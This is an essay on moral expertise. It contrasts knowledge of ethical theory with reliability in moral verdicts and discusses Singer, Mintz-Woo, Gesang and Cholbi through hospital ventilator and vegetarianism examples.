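# Expertise in ethical theory and expertise in knowing what is right

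## What "moral expertise" can mean

Moral expertise is superior knowledge or skill in moral matters. Philosophers have argued since Plato's time about whether anyone has it, and the question became practical when hospitals and governments began asking people trained in ethics for advice on hard decisions. The question is hard partly because the phrase covers two abilities that need not go together. One is knowing ethical theory well enough to explain what philosophers have argued and what follows from it. The other is being right more often than other people about what someone should do. Some people have the first ability, but it is much more controversial whether they, or anyone else, have the second.

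A hospital case shows the difference. Suppose a woman lies unconscious on a ventilator and has left no written wishes. Her daughter wants the treatment stopped, her son wants it continued, and the doctors ask the hospital's ethicist for help. An ethicist is trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics and works on moral questions professionally. Hospitals often face such disagreements. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, a collection of essays on bioethics, give as a common example a man who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous leg. His wife begs the surgeon to operate, and his son says his father would rather die than live disabled.

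The ethicist at the ventilator might explain what a moral theory implies. The son may believe in the sanctity of human life, the doctrine that every human life has equal worth whatever its quality. The philosopher Peter Singer points out in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015) that the Roman Catholic tradition, which teaches this doctrine, also allows doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness. The usual justifications are that the treatment is "extraordinary" or the burden disproportionate, but Singer argues that both rest on a judgment about quality of life, which the doctrine rules out. If he is right, the son cannot consistently accept both the doctrine and the permission. This does not yet give him an answer, because, as Singer grants, he could give up either one.

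The ethicist might instead report the law and the medical facts, such as how likely the woman is to wake, who has the authority to decide when two adult children disagree, and what the hospital's policy requires. Doctors and lawyers usually know these things better than philosophers, though an ethicist who has worked on hospital wards for years will have learned a good deal about them.

An ethicist can also help by laying out which considerations conflict, here what the woman would have chosen and whether more weeks on the machine would do her any good. The brother and sister may find that they are both guessing at their mother's wishes and guessing differently. This kind of help is hard to classify because it looks neutral but requires someone to decide which considerations to include. An ethicist who includes the son's religious convictions and leaves out the shortage of intensive-care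 beds has already made a moral judgment of a sort.

Or the ethicist might say that the doctors ought to stop the ventilator. This is a verdict, an all-things-considered judgment that an act or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required.

Davis (2017), in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, sorts the roles open to philosophers in a similar way. A "resource" supplies information on request, such as how Augustine's theory of virtue applies to a problem. A "counselor" asks questions that help people structure their own thinking, an "adviser" recommends or condemns courses of action, and a "decision-maker" gives orders. Davis thinks that training in philosophy prepares people to be resources and counselors but gives them no special authority as advisers. Other philosophers disagree about advisers, though hardly anyone disputes that philosophical training prepares people to be resources.

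### Theory and verdicts, general and domain-specific

Theory expertise is superior knowledge of moral theories, concepts, arguments and literature, and skill in working out their implications. The theories are mostly normative, meaning that they give general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. The best known are consequentialism, which is based on outcomes, deontology, which is based on duties and rights, and virtue ethics, which is based on good character. Watson and Guidry-Grimes call this expertise "academic moral expertise" and consider its existence uncontroversial. A scholar who has advanced degrees in moral philosophy and publishes in the field has it.

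Verdict expertise means being more reliable than others at judging what is right or wrong, in general or in particular cases. Gesang (2010), in *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?*, uses a stricter test that requires moral experts to be correct with high probability and for the right reasons. The requirement about reasons excludes people who are right by luck. It may also exclude people who are reliably right but cannot say why, so it is better to leave it out of the basic definition and argue about it separately.

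A person can have either ability without living well. Verdict expertise concerns only judgment, so an ethicist who is right about ventilators may still be a bad parent. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, distinguish moral experts who know or understand more than most people from those who behave better than most, and argue that a person can be one without being the other. Watson and Guidry-Grimes quote the philosopher Julia Driver's example of Satan, who might have superior moral knowledge but whose advice it would be unwise to take because he lies.

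A second distinction concerns scope. A person can claim general moral expertise, which covers all moral questions, or domain-specific moral expertise, which covers only the moral questions of one field, such as medicine. Either scope can apply to either ability, so there are four combinations.

| | Theory expertise | Verdict expertise |
|---|---|---|
| General | A professor who can explain the main normative theories and the standard objections to each | A person whose judgments are more reliable than other people's on promises, war, meat-eating and ventilators alike |
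| Domain-specific | A bioethicist who knows the literature on withdrawing life support | A person who judges more reliably than others when to withdraw life support, and claims nothing about war |

Scope matters partly because the answers to moral questions depend on facts. Judging the ventilator case requires knowing what prolonged ventilation does to a body, which doesn't help with the ethics of taxation. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, concludes that most people can become moral experts in a few fields at best, because few have time to master the facts of many.

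### Valid and sound arguments

Logic supplies a more exact way to draw the line between theory and verdicts. The daughter might reason like this:

1. It is wrong to continue a treatment that the patient would have refused.
2. This patient would have refused the ventilator.
3. Therefore it is wrong to continue the ventilator.

The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It is sound if its premises are also true. The first premise is a moral claim and the second is a factual one, and the son can dispute either. He can say that his mother always told him she would fight to the end, or he can accept that she would have refused but deny that this settles the matter.

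He can also produce an argument of his own: it is wrong to withdraw a treatment that is keeping a human being alive; the ventilator is keeping his mother alive; therefore it is wrong to withdraw it. The doctors must either continue the ventilator or withdraw it, so the two conclusions leave them no permissible option. Anyone who thinks at least one course must be permissible has to say that one of the arguments is unsound. Since both are valid, identifying the unsound one requires knowing which premises are true.

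Mintz-Woo builds two definitions on this difference. Both speak of a "normative position", which can be any combination of moral theories, principles and judgments.

Strong Moral Experts know, or at least reliably believe, the correct normative position. They can reliably infer the correct and important moral conclusions from that position and the relevant facts.

Weak Moral Experts know a set of normative positions that are "taken to be potentially correct", which in practice are the ones philosophers currently take seriously. They can reliably draw valid and important conclusions from those positions and the relevant facts.

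Each definition has a moral, a factual and a skill component, and the important difference is in the moral one. In the quarrel over the ventilator, a Weak Moral Expert could set out both arguments, say which theories support which opening premise, and warn the son what else he will have to accept if he keeps his. A Strong Moral Expert could also say whose argument is sound. Mintz-Woo, who holds that philosophers can help the public as Weak Moral Experts, uses "valid" to cover good inductive reasoning and inference to the best explanation as well as strict deduction. This is sensible, because few real moral arguments are simple syllogisms.

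Weak Moral Expertise is close to theory expertise. Strong Moral Expertise matches verdict expertise less closely, because a Strong Moral Expert reasons from a correct position to a verdict, whereas verdict expertise requires only reliable verdicts, however the person reaches them. An experienced nurse who has never thought about moral theory but is nearly always right about when to stop treatment has verdict expertise. Whether she is also a Strong Moral Expert depends on whether a stock of good judgments about patients counts as a "position". Mintz-Woo considers someone who grasps the correct position by perfect intuition and knows nothing of its rivals, but sets the case aside as unlikely, remarking that a moral prodigy is harder to imagine than a chess prodigy. This dismissal may be too quick, because people who think good moral judgment comes from experience would consider the nurse the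 normal case.

### Rival labels

The literature has no standard terms for this distinction. Mintz-Woo lists three other pairs of labels for the same or similar distinctions, and Watson and Guidry-Grimes use their own pair. The rest of this report uses "theory expertise" and "verdict expertise", and the table gives their nearest equivalents.

| Labels | Nearer to theory expertise | Nearer to verdict expertise | Where the match is loose |
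|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong (Mintz-Woo) | Weak | Strong | Strong experts reason from a correct position; verdict expertise requires only reliable verdicts |
| Narrow and broad | Narrow | Broad | The same words could suggest one field as against all fields |
| Semi and full | Semi | Full | Gesang credits semi-experts with better verdicts as well |
| Ethical and moral | Ethical | Moral | Many philosophers use the two words interchangeably |
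| Academic and practical (Watson and Guidry-Grimes) | Academic | Practical | Practical expertise includes skill in advising staff and families |

According to *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014), Gesang considers philosophers "semi-experts" whose moral judgments are better founded than ordinary people's and more likely to be right. This is a modest claim to verdict expertise. For Gesang, philosophers are only "semi" experts because moral judgment also depends on intuitions, which laypeople have too, so a philosopher cannot tell a layperson "your opinion is false" in the way a physicist could. "Semi-expert" is the label most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a name for someone with theory expertise alone.

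The words "ethical" and "moral" are not much clearer. Some authors use "ethics expertise" only for the theoretical kind, while Mintz-Woo notes that others use it as a general term for both kinds.

### More expert than whom?

Expertise is comparative, and it comes in degrees. On Mintz-Woo's definitions, a person becomes more of a Weak Moral Expert by learning more positions, learning more of the relevant facts, or getting better at drawing inferences, and there need not be a point at which expertise begins. So the claim that an ethicist has verdict expertise is incomplete until someone says who the ethicist is being compared with. It could be the general public, the doctors on the ward, or the daughter, who has known the patient all her life and may be a far better judge of what the patient would have wanted.

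Whether someone counts as an expert can depend on the standard used. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a disagreement among philosophers who define expertise by true beliefs. Some require an expert to have more true beliefs than false ones in the subject, and others require only more true beliefs than other people have. If an ethicist gets four out of ten hard cases right and most people get three, the ethicist is an expert by the second standard but not by the first. These figures are invented; real ones would require an agreed list of correct answers, which nobody has for hard moral cases. Verdict expertise, as defined above, is comparative, so it is easier to have and less impressive than people often suppose.

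Priaulx and colleagues think that much of the resistance to the idea of moral experts comes from forgetting this. Critics assume that an expert has absolute authority to dictate what is right, or that only a few people can have expertise, but hardly any defender of moral expertise claims either. Priaulx and colleagues prefer a theory from the sociology of science on which expertise ranges from specialist skills to skills that nearly everyone has, such as riding a bicycle in traffic. Ordinary moral competence then already counts as a kind of expertise. This is a broader use of the word than in the definitions above, which require an expert to be better than someone else. On either use, an expert need not have absolute authority. An ethicist can be somewhat more reliable than the son and still be wrong about the son's mother, and the son is entitled to ask for reasons.

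### The mid-century disclaimer

The modern debate grew out of the view, held by leading British philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century, that moral philosophy could not tell anyone how to act. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers", and that they had no special information about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer, who thought that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, wrote in 1949 that all moral theories, as philosophy, are neutral about conduct, and that it was "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) quoted both passages and rejected them, arguing that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach soundly based conclusions more often than someone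 who does not.

Singer later decided that this had been at least partly unfair to Broad. In the 2015 lecture, he pointed out that Broad's remark comes from an essay on the wartime tribunals that heard conscientious objectors' claims. Broad argued there that the tribunals had an almost impossible task and that this was a strong reason not to set them up, which comes very close to telling a government what it ought to do. Broad also thought philosophers should clear up confusions in people's moral beliefs and see whether those beliefs form a coherent system. But Singer found a passage from a decade earlier in which Broad compared learning to act rightly from ethical theory with learning golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight. Broad thus granted philosophers theory expertise but doubted that it helped much in reaching verdicts. Singer credited them with much the same skills, clarity about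 concepts and a grasp of the logic of moral argument, but thought that people who have those skills will more often be right.

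## The view that ethicists are experts in theories and arguments only

Like Broad, several later philosophers claim little authority for ethicists' moral verdicts, but they argue that expertise in moral theory is still useful to the public. They hold that an ethicist can tell people what follows from a moral theory but has no special authority to tell them whether the theory is true.

Mintz-Woo gives the fullest recent defence. He grants the sceptics nearly everything, to see how much a defender of philosophers can claim while assuming as little as possible. Moral philosophers have read the same books and still disagree widely. Some of them hold that a person who does the right thing only because she was told to doesn't get full moral credit, or that a moral belief taken on someone else's word is never knowledge. Mintz-Woo doesn't commit himself to these claims, but argues that even if they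 were all true, philosophers could help people form moral beliefs.

### Mintz-Woo's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral philosophers know the moral theories that are currently serious candidates for the truth, and know them better than other people do.
2. They can draw valid inferences from those theories and the relevant facts, including inferences that a newcomer would miss.
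3. Those inferences show people what they would be committed to if they accepted a given theory.
4. People who can see the implications of several theories can compare them in the light of their own values, and choose.
5. So philosophers can help people choose among moral theories without telling them which one is correct.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Mintz-Woo also believes that philosophy teaches inference more explicitly than most disciplines do, but concedes that people in other disciplines might dispute this. He thinks nobody could reasonably dispute that philosophers know more about moral theories.

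The fourth premise removes the need for deference, which means adopting a verdict because someone else holds it. The philosopher offers a conditional claim, such as "if you think suffering matters equally whoever feels it, then you should object to this farm." The listener can check the reasoning and then decide whether to accept the condition. Mintz-Woo describes people at this stage as comparing "baskets" of theories and implications, and he expects different people to weigh the same baskets differently.

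Mintz-Woo limits philosophers' expertise to theories and arguments because a political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral theory just as reliably as a philosopher does. Even if one of these groups were more reliable than the others, nobody has a dependable way of finding out which. The limited claim also lets him say that moral philosophy makes progress, because philosophers know more than they used to about what each theory implies, even though they may never agree on one.

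Versions of this view arose from practical work several decades ago. By the 1980s philosophers were sitting on public bodies. Mary Warnock, for instance, chaired the British government's inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology from 1982 to 1984. In *Moral Expertise: A Problem in the Professional Ethics of Professional Ethicists*, Crosthwaite (1995) asked what such people were experts in. Mintz-Woo cites her for the claim that moral philosophers know more than their colleagues about moral theories and how to use them. He takes the distinction between weak and strong expertise from the same literature, in which he includes J. W. Nickel's *Philosophy and Policy* (1988) and a 1998 article by Yoder. He warns, however, that not all the earlier definitions match his own.

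Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, also denies that moral philosophers are experts in knowing what is right, but for a different reason. He rejects some of the usual arguments for this view, including the argument from disagreement among philosophers. As Mintz-Woo reports it, his own argument is that moral philosophy draws so heavily on common-sense morality that philosophers can hardly claim access to moral judgments the public lacks.

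### Who does the weighing

Choosing among theories by comparing their implications is a version of reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous. A person starts with her "considered judgments", the moral judgments she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that fit and explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she can revise either one, and she keeps adjusting until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. In the "wide" form that most philosophers prefer, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them.

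Philosophers usually carry out reflective equilibrium alone. The political philosopher Avner de Shalit thinks they should involve the public, and proposes a method that uses "not only the public's intuitions but also the public's theories". Mintz-Woo calls this *public initial* reflective equilibrium, because the public's values enter at the beginning, as material for philosophers to weigh. He defends the reverse, *public final* reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers work out the arguments and members of the public do the weighing. In an earlier reply to de Shalit, *Public values in the right place*, Mintz-Woo (2020) made the same point using a distinction from the philosophy of science. He argued that public values belong in the "context of justification", where people accept or reject claims, and not in the "context of discovery", where investigators gather their materials.

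Mintz-Woo mentions vegetarian diets as a topic on which philosophers could help in this way. To illustrate, suppose a woman is wondering whether to give up meat. She believes that tormenting a dog for fun is wrong, that eating chicken is fine, and that people matter more than animals. She reads three articles by philosophers.

One is by a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. The utilitarian explains that if suffering counts no matter who feels it, then the suffering of chickens in crowded sheds counts, and the pleasure of cheap meat is unlikely to outweigh it. But a utilitarian has trouble objecting to the painless killing of an animal that has lived well, provided another equally happy animal takes its place. The second writer, who believes in animal rights, objects even to that killing, and accepts that this rules out the most humane farms as well. The third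 writer thinks morality consists of rules that people could agree on. Chickens can't make agreements, so on this theory they have no direct claims on anyone. But babies can't make agreements either, so the writer has to explain to her why babies are different.

The woman might now decide that her belief about the dog commits her to giving up factory-farmed chicken. She might instead keep eating it and look for a relevant difference between chickens and dogs, or buy meat only from farms that treat animals well. None of the three writers needs to know which choice is correct to have helped her.

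Under de Shalit's method, a philosopher might instead ask passengers on a bus what they think about eating meat. One says animals are there for us to eat, and another says he could never eat an animal he had met. The philosopher tidies up these remarks, drops any that seem hopeless, and uses the rest to help build a theory.

Mintz-Woo worries about philosophers dropping some of the passengers' values. A philosopher without verdict expertise has no special right to decide which values are too implausible to keep, and may throw out a good idea because the passenger put it badly. Mintz-Woo also argues that the passengers cannot compare theories properly until someone tells them what the theories imply. The woman might reject utilitarianism because it would require her to give up cheap chicken, and then discover that the rights theory would require the same. Losing cheap chicken would then be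 no reason to prefer the rights theory. Philosophers call theories in this position "companions in guilt".

Mintz-Woo considers these reasons decisive, which seems too strong. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, Baderin defends using public opinion at the start, but only as a source of judgments about cases. She argues that philosophers' judgments about cases are more likely to be tainted by the principles they already hold. De Shalit's approach has also become more systematic than talking to people on a bus. *Dynamic Public Reflective Equilibrium* describes a version that used in-depth interviews with providers and recipients of social services to develop a measure of disadvantage.

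Mintz-Woo's own account gives philosophers a reason to learn what the public thinks before they work out theories. He holds that an inference is important when it bears on philosophers' or ordinary people's intuitions in a surprising way, and philosophers cannot tell what will surprise ordinary people without knowing what they think. Philosophers could collect the public's judgments about cases, work out the theories, and still leave the final weighing to the public.

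### When to present one theory and when to present many

An ethicist can increase her theory expertise by learning one theory in depth or by learning many. Mintz-Woo thinks the better choice depends on her role and on what she expects others to contribute. A philosopher who writes for a newspaper may act as a "partisan" and give only the utilitarian argument for vegetarianism, as long as she expects others to publish arguments from different starting points. If she expects nobody else to write, she should also indicate how other theories bear on the question.

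A hospital ethicist is usually the only philosopher in the room, and the patients may hold almost any values. She should therefore be what Mintz-Woo calls a "conduit for the discipline", able to work with many theories, including the one closest to the patient's own outlook, and explain how each applies. The same reasoning applies to government commissions. The philosopher Hegstad has argued that when members represent a variety of moral views, each can reasonably defend her own. But a lone philosopher on a commission should set out several positions and show where they agree and disagree. Mintz-Woo has done some work of this kind as a volunteer expert for Ireland's Carbon Budgets Working Group in 2024 and 2025.

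This is reasonable advice, but the permission to be partisan depends on the audience hearing the other side, and someone who reads one article about vegetarianism may never read another. Readers may also overlook that the argument is conditional. In *Political Philosophy as Love of Wisdom*, a reply to de Shalit, van der Vossen (2020) points out that people take a speaker who argues from a premise to be endorsing it. His example is the argument that a country should admit more immigrants because they are good for its economy. Van der Vossen favours open borders, but he thinks this argument makes respectable the false idea that a country may put its own prosperity first even when doing so leaves other people much worse off. He calls it "too cute" to reply that one was asserting only the conditional.

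The same goes for the article on vegetarianism. Most readers will think the author is telling them to stop eating meat, and they may give her verdict extra weight because she is a philosopher. A partisan who wants to stay within her expertise in theory has to say plainly that the conclusion holds only for people who accept the premises.

### Nielsen's doubt and the evidence on reasoning

The philosopher Kai Nielsen doubted that philosophers have even this expertise. In 1987 he wrote that they have no "bright new analytical tools" that would give them a grasp of moral problems that a lawyer, a novelist or a historian could not get. Mintz-Woo concedes to Nielsen that careful thinking does not belong to any profession, but replies that philosophers still know the theories better.

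*Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2024) offers some evidence on careful thinking. It reviews earlier research and reanalyses a survey that included tests of logic and of reflectiveness, the habit of checking a tempting answer before giving it. Among people without doctorates or professional degrees, those who had studied philosophy generally did much better. But philosophers with doctorates did no better than physicians, lawyers and others with comparable degrees. This seems to support Nielsen, although both groups scored near the top of the scale, so the tests could not have detected much difference between them.

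Prinzing and Vazquez could not tell from these data whether philosophy had improved anyone's thinking, because people who already reason well may choose to study it. The students they tested in the first week of an introductory philosophy course gave more correct answers on a reflection test than any comparison group of American adults, including adults with graduate degrees, and a week of philosophy is unlikely to explain that.

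*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy. It compared scores on the admission tests for graduate school and law school, adjusting for students' scores on the SAT, a test taken before college. After this adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the graduate test, against 540 for other students, and 157 out of 180 on the law test, against 155. Both averages were the highest of the 57 majors compared. On the mathematical part of the graduate test, philosophy majors did no better than other students.

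Self-selection clearly affected these results too, because students with higher verbal scores before college were more likely to choose philosophy. The adjustment may not remove all of this effect. As Prinzing and Vazquez point out, the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have started college with an advantage in logic that it did not measure.

This uncertainty does little harm to the view that ethicists are experts in theories and arguments. Mintz-Woo notes that his argument depends on philosophers being good at drawing inferences, whether or not they learned this by studying philosophy. The source of the skill would matter to a hospital considering a philosophy course to improve its doctors' reasoning, but it matters much less to one that wants to hire someone who already reasons well.

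The tests had no questions about what is right or wrong, so high scores are not evidence of expertise in knowing what is right. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) say in a popular article about the study that their measures cannot show whether philosophy majors use their abilities for truth and justice or for "personal gain and glory". The studies also compared students and graduates in general, and most philosophy majors never become ethicists.

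So Nielsen may well be right about reasoning skill, at least when ethicists are compared with other highly educated people. The case for ethicists then depends on their knowledge of theories, which helps only someone whose problem is partly theoretical. The woman deciding about meat might learn more from visiting a chicken farm. She would still have to work out how what she saw there bears on her other beliefs, and a philosopher could help with that.

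### Valid arguments for false conclusions

Suppose a philosopher argues that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims on others, that newborn babies cannot make agreements, and that newborns therefore have no such claims. The argument is valid, but nearly everyone would reject its conclusion. It may seem odd to call someone an expert for producing arguments like this.

Mintz-Woo can reply that the argument is useful because the conclusion is so hard to accept. Anyone attracted to the premise about agreements now has a reason to give it up or amend it. People who already dislike a theory will treat its implications as further evidence against it, and he guesses that spelling the implications out makes the theory look more ridiculous to them. He admits that this is an empirical claim someone should test.

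The guess is about people who disagree with the theory, but the greater danger lies with people who like it. Someone strongly attached to a false premise may follow a skilful argument to a terrible conclusion and feel better justified than before. Mintz-Woo has no guarantee against this. He accepts that philosophers can build convincing cases for moral falsehoods as well as for truths, and that people may not end up believing the truth. He promises only that people will understand their options better, and someone who understands her options very well can still choose the wrong one.

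He also explains why some philosophers feel sure that they do more than this. Working out the implications of a theory one believes feels the same whether or not the theory is true, so a philosopher who mistakenly thought she had verdict expertise would not notice the mistake.

### Who chooses the theories?

The hardest problem for this view is its claim that ethicists' expertise doesn't require moral judgment. No ethicist can present every theory or every implication, so ethicists must choose which to present. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the principles that might fit a person's judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals. If choosing well requires knowing what matters morally, then expertise in theories already includes some of the ability that the view's defenders meant to leave out.

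Mintz-Woo tries to avoid the difficulty by letting current opinion among philosophers determine which theories count as "potentially correct". He says he chose this standard for practical reasons and that it implies nothing about who is tracking the truth. An ethicist can then report which theories philosophers take seriously without evaluating the theories.

This protects the individual ethicist, but philosophers still chose which theories to put on the list. The theory that only the interests of one ethnic group count can be consistent, and consistency is the only requirement that Mintz-Woo definitely imposes. Philosophers leave that theory off the list because they judge it to be monstrous. They are surely right, but that is a moral judgment, and an ethicist who presents their list passes it on. Other omissions may be less harmless. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers' values probably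 do not represent the public's, and that philosophy has less to offer a person whose values no philosopher has considered.

Choosing which inferences to report raises the same difficulty. Utilitarianism has endless implications for the chicken dinner, most of them trivial. The ethicist will mention the birds' suffering, and she may also mention the slaughterhouse workers' injuries or the farmer's livelihood. Mintz-Woo's test of importance is whether an inference clashes with people's intuitions in a surprising way, which a psychologist could find out with a questionnaire. But an inference can matter greatly without surprising anyone, and his definition of weak expertise also requires the conclusions to be "morally relevant". It is hard to see how an ethicist could judge relevance without some sense of what counts morally.

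Choosing which considerations to mention does take moral judgment, though less than it may seem. Judging that the birds' suffering and the farmer's livelihood both deserve a mention is much easier than judging whether the woman should give up meat. Most thoughtful people can make the first judgment, including people who disagree about the second, so an ethicist could draw up a decent shortlist of considerations with ordinary moral judgment and no expertise in knowing what is right.

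But the claim that the public need not defer to anyone has to be weakened. The woman can check each argument she reads, but she can't easily check whether the ethicist left any out, so she has to trust the ethicist's judgment about what to include. It would help to consult several ethicists, particularly from different traditions, and to ask each of them what they had left out and why. Their answers would be partly moral, and she would have to assess them with the moral judgment she already had.

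## The view that knowing ethical theory leads to better moral verdicts

If ethicists need some moral judgment to decide which considerations to mention, their training might improve that judgment. Singer argued in *Moral Experts* that it does, and that people who are good at ethical theory should be better than others at reaching moral verdicts. If he is right, the woman who read three philosophers on eating meat had reason to care about each one's conclusion as well as the arguments.

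### Singer's argument

Singer was partly answering the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it. Ryle observed that people may stop caring about the difference but never forget it, and he inferred that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that honesty and charity are fairly simple on their own but can conflict. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man might have to choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right does not settle which she should do, and plenty of well-meaning people have been badly misguided.

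Singer thought a good person could live without thinking through moral questions only if her society's moral code were perfect and undisputed. Otherwise she has to think them through, and he gave the example of someone wondering whether to eat meat. She needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether giving up meat would leave the world with more food or less. She has to decide which of these facts are relevant and combine them with her moral views. She might do this by comparing the happiness and suffering each choice would cause, or by imagining herself in the position of everyone affected. She also has to watch for bias from liking meat.

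His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reaching a good verdict on a hard question takes information, clear concepts, sound argument and some protection against bias.
2. Moral philosophers understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument better than most people.
3. They can think about moral questions full-time, so they have more time to gather information and consider it.
4. So moral philosophers should, in general, reach right or soundly based conclusions more often than other people.

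Singer's phrase "right, or soundly based", quoted by Priaulx and colleagues, leaves some room for a weaker claim. Verdict expertise requires conclusions to be right, but a conclusion can be soundly based, in the sense that someone reasoned carefully to it from good evidence, and still be wrong. People who credit philosophers only with theory expertise could accept that philosophers' conclusions are better based, but they would deny that those conclusions are more often right.

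Singer (1982) returned to the subject ten years later in *Ethics and Experts. 1. How do we decide?*. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, finds four advantages of philosophers in that paper: a better grasp of the logic of arguments, clearer moral concepts, superior knowledge of moral theories and their implications, and much more time. Time is the least distinctive of these, since a journalist who spends a year investigating slaughterhouses also has plenty of it and will probably know more than a philosopher about what happens inside them.

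### Intuitions that philosophers share with everyone else

In *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?*, Gesang defends a more modest conclusion than Singer's. He considers two accounts of what justifies a moral judgment. According to deductivism, a judgment is justified if it follows from a justified principle and the facts. According to the coherence theory, it is justified if it fits well with a person's other moral beliefs, including her intuitions, which are the judgments about cases that strike her as correct before she applies any theory. Gesang thinks both accounts give some support to the existence of moral experts. He holds a version of the coherence theory that makes philosophers only "semi-experts", because they may be better than other people at finding principles that fit a set of intuitions but don't start with better intuitions. Priaulx and colleagues report that he still sees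 good reasons to put philosophers on political committees and to take their judgments very seriously.

Such a committee might discuss whether parents may choose the sex of an embryo. The philosopher argues that the choice harms nobody and that parents already make decisions that affect which children they have. Another member feels that choosing a daughter this way treats the child like a purchase. The philosopher can ask whether the same feeling would condemn parents who adopt and ask for a girl. If the other member considers this and still feels that choosing an embryo is wrong, then on Gesang's view the philosopher can't simply tell her that she is mistaken. Archard and the philosopher Christopher Cowley conclude that philosophers' verdicts deserve no special weight because philosophers rely on ordinary moral judgments, but Gesang concludes that their verdicts deserve somewhat more weight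 than other people's.

### Whether a moral expert must know the correct theory

Singer and Gesang both regard knowledge of moral theories as an advantage that philosophers have. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues for the stronger claim that any moral expert would have to know the correct moral theory, or at least the best one, though he takes no position on whether moral experts exist. On his view, if utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert must be a utilitarian and use utilitarianism to support her advice.

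Cholbi starts from the idea that people consult experts when they cannot answer a question well enough by themselves and want an answer they can act on. A moral expert must therefore know much more about right and wrong than ordinary people, who already know that there is a presumption against deceiving or hurting others. Cholbi calls this the epistemic condition. Other people must also be justified in trusting what the expert tells them, which he calls the testimonial condition. Someone could meet the epistemic condition without meeting the testimonial one.

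Cholbi's main opponent is Dien Ho, who argued in 2016 that moral experts do not need the correct theory. Ho compared them to physicists, who are still considered experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible and physicists have not settled how to replace them. Cholbi replies that theoretical disputes are harmless in physics when the rival theories predict the same observations. In ethics, the counterpart of an observation is a judgment about a case, such as whether a doctor may hasten a dying patient's death at her request. People consult a moral expert precisely when they disagree or are unsure about the case.

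Cholbi also argues that a moral theory has to explain verdicts as well as predict them. If utilitarianism is true, facts about the patient's welfare are what make it permissible to hasten her death. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a person must know the explanation to know the verdict. People knew, for example, that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew why.

The testimonial condition gives Cholbi a better argument. Someone who seeks advice because her own judgments conflict has little reason to accept a bare verdict from a stranger. She needs reasons, and fairly general ones, to resolve the conflict. Cholbi's example is the particularist, who shares Jonathan Dancy's view that morality cannot be reduced to principles because a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another. A particularist might be right about every case, but she could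 not appeal to a principle to show this, and comparisons with other cases would prove little, so it is hard to see why anyone should believe her.

According to Cholbi, people who are not experts can still run some checks on a moral adviser. They should distrust one who contradicts herself, treats similar cases differently without being able to say why, or has no answer to simple objections. He admits that supporters of rival theories may pass these checks equally well. So a hospital could use the checks to turn down a muddled ethicist, but not to choose between a consistent utilitarian and a consistent follower of Kant.

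Cholbi's requirement makes Singer's conclusion harder to reach. A professor who can explain utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and virtue ethics equally well is an expert in ethical theory, but to be a moral expert in Cholbi's sense, she must also have chosen the correct theory.

### From better reasoning to truer conclusions

Philosophers get their first moral beliefs from parents, friends, religion and experience, as everyone else does, and their training mostly improves how they reason about those beliefs. Singer's argument therefore also needs the premise that better reasoning leads to truer conclusions even when the reasoner starts from beliefs no better than anyone else's. Without that premise, philosophers' verdicts might be better argued than other people's but no more often correct.

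Good reasoning can make things worse. Suppose a woman believes that it is always wrong to break a promise. She has promised to return a friend's car by six, and on the way she sees an injured cyclist by the road. Stopping would make her late. She correctly infers that her belief requires her to drive on, and she does. A driver who was worse at logic, or who didn't think about it at all, would probably have stopped.

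The same inference could also have exposed the mistake. Suppose the woman is certain that nobody may leave an injured person by the road. Once she sees that her belief about promises would require her to do just that, she knows that one of the two beliefs is false, and she makes an exception to the rule about promises. Her view improves because she also had a true belief and trusted it more than the false one. She could not have worked out which belief to give up by logic alone.

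Much of Singer's own work uses inference to expose mistakes. Most people believe it would be seriously wrong to let a small child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they do not condemn someone who fails to give a similar amount to save a child's life in a poor country. Singer has examined several ways of reconciling these beliefs and thinks they all fail. As with the son's beliefs about life support, a reader could restore consistency by giving up either one. But hardly anyone decides that it is all right to let the child drown, because almost everyone is surer about the pond than about foreign aid. The argument leads to the truth only if this greater confidence is justified.

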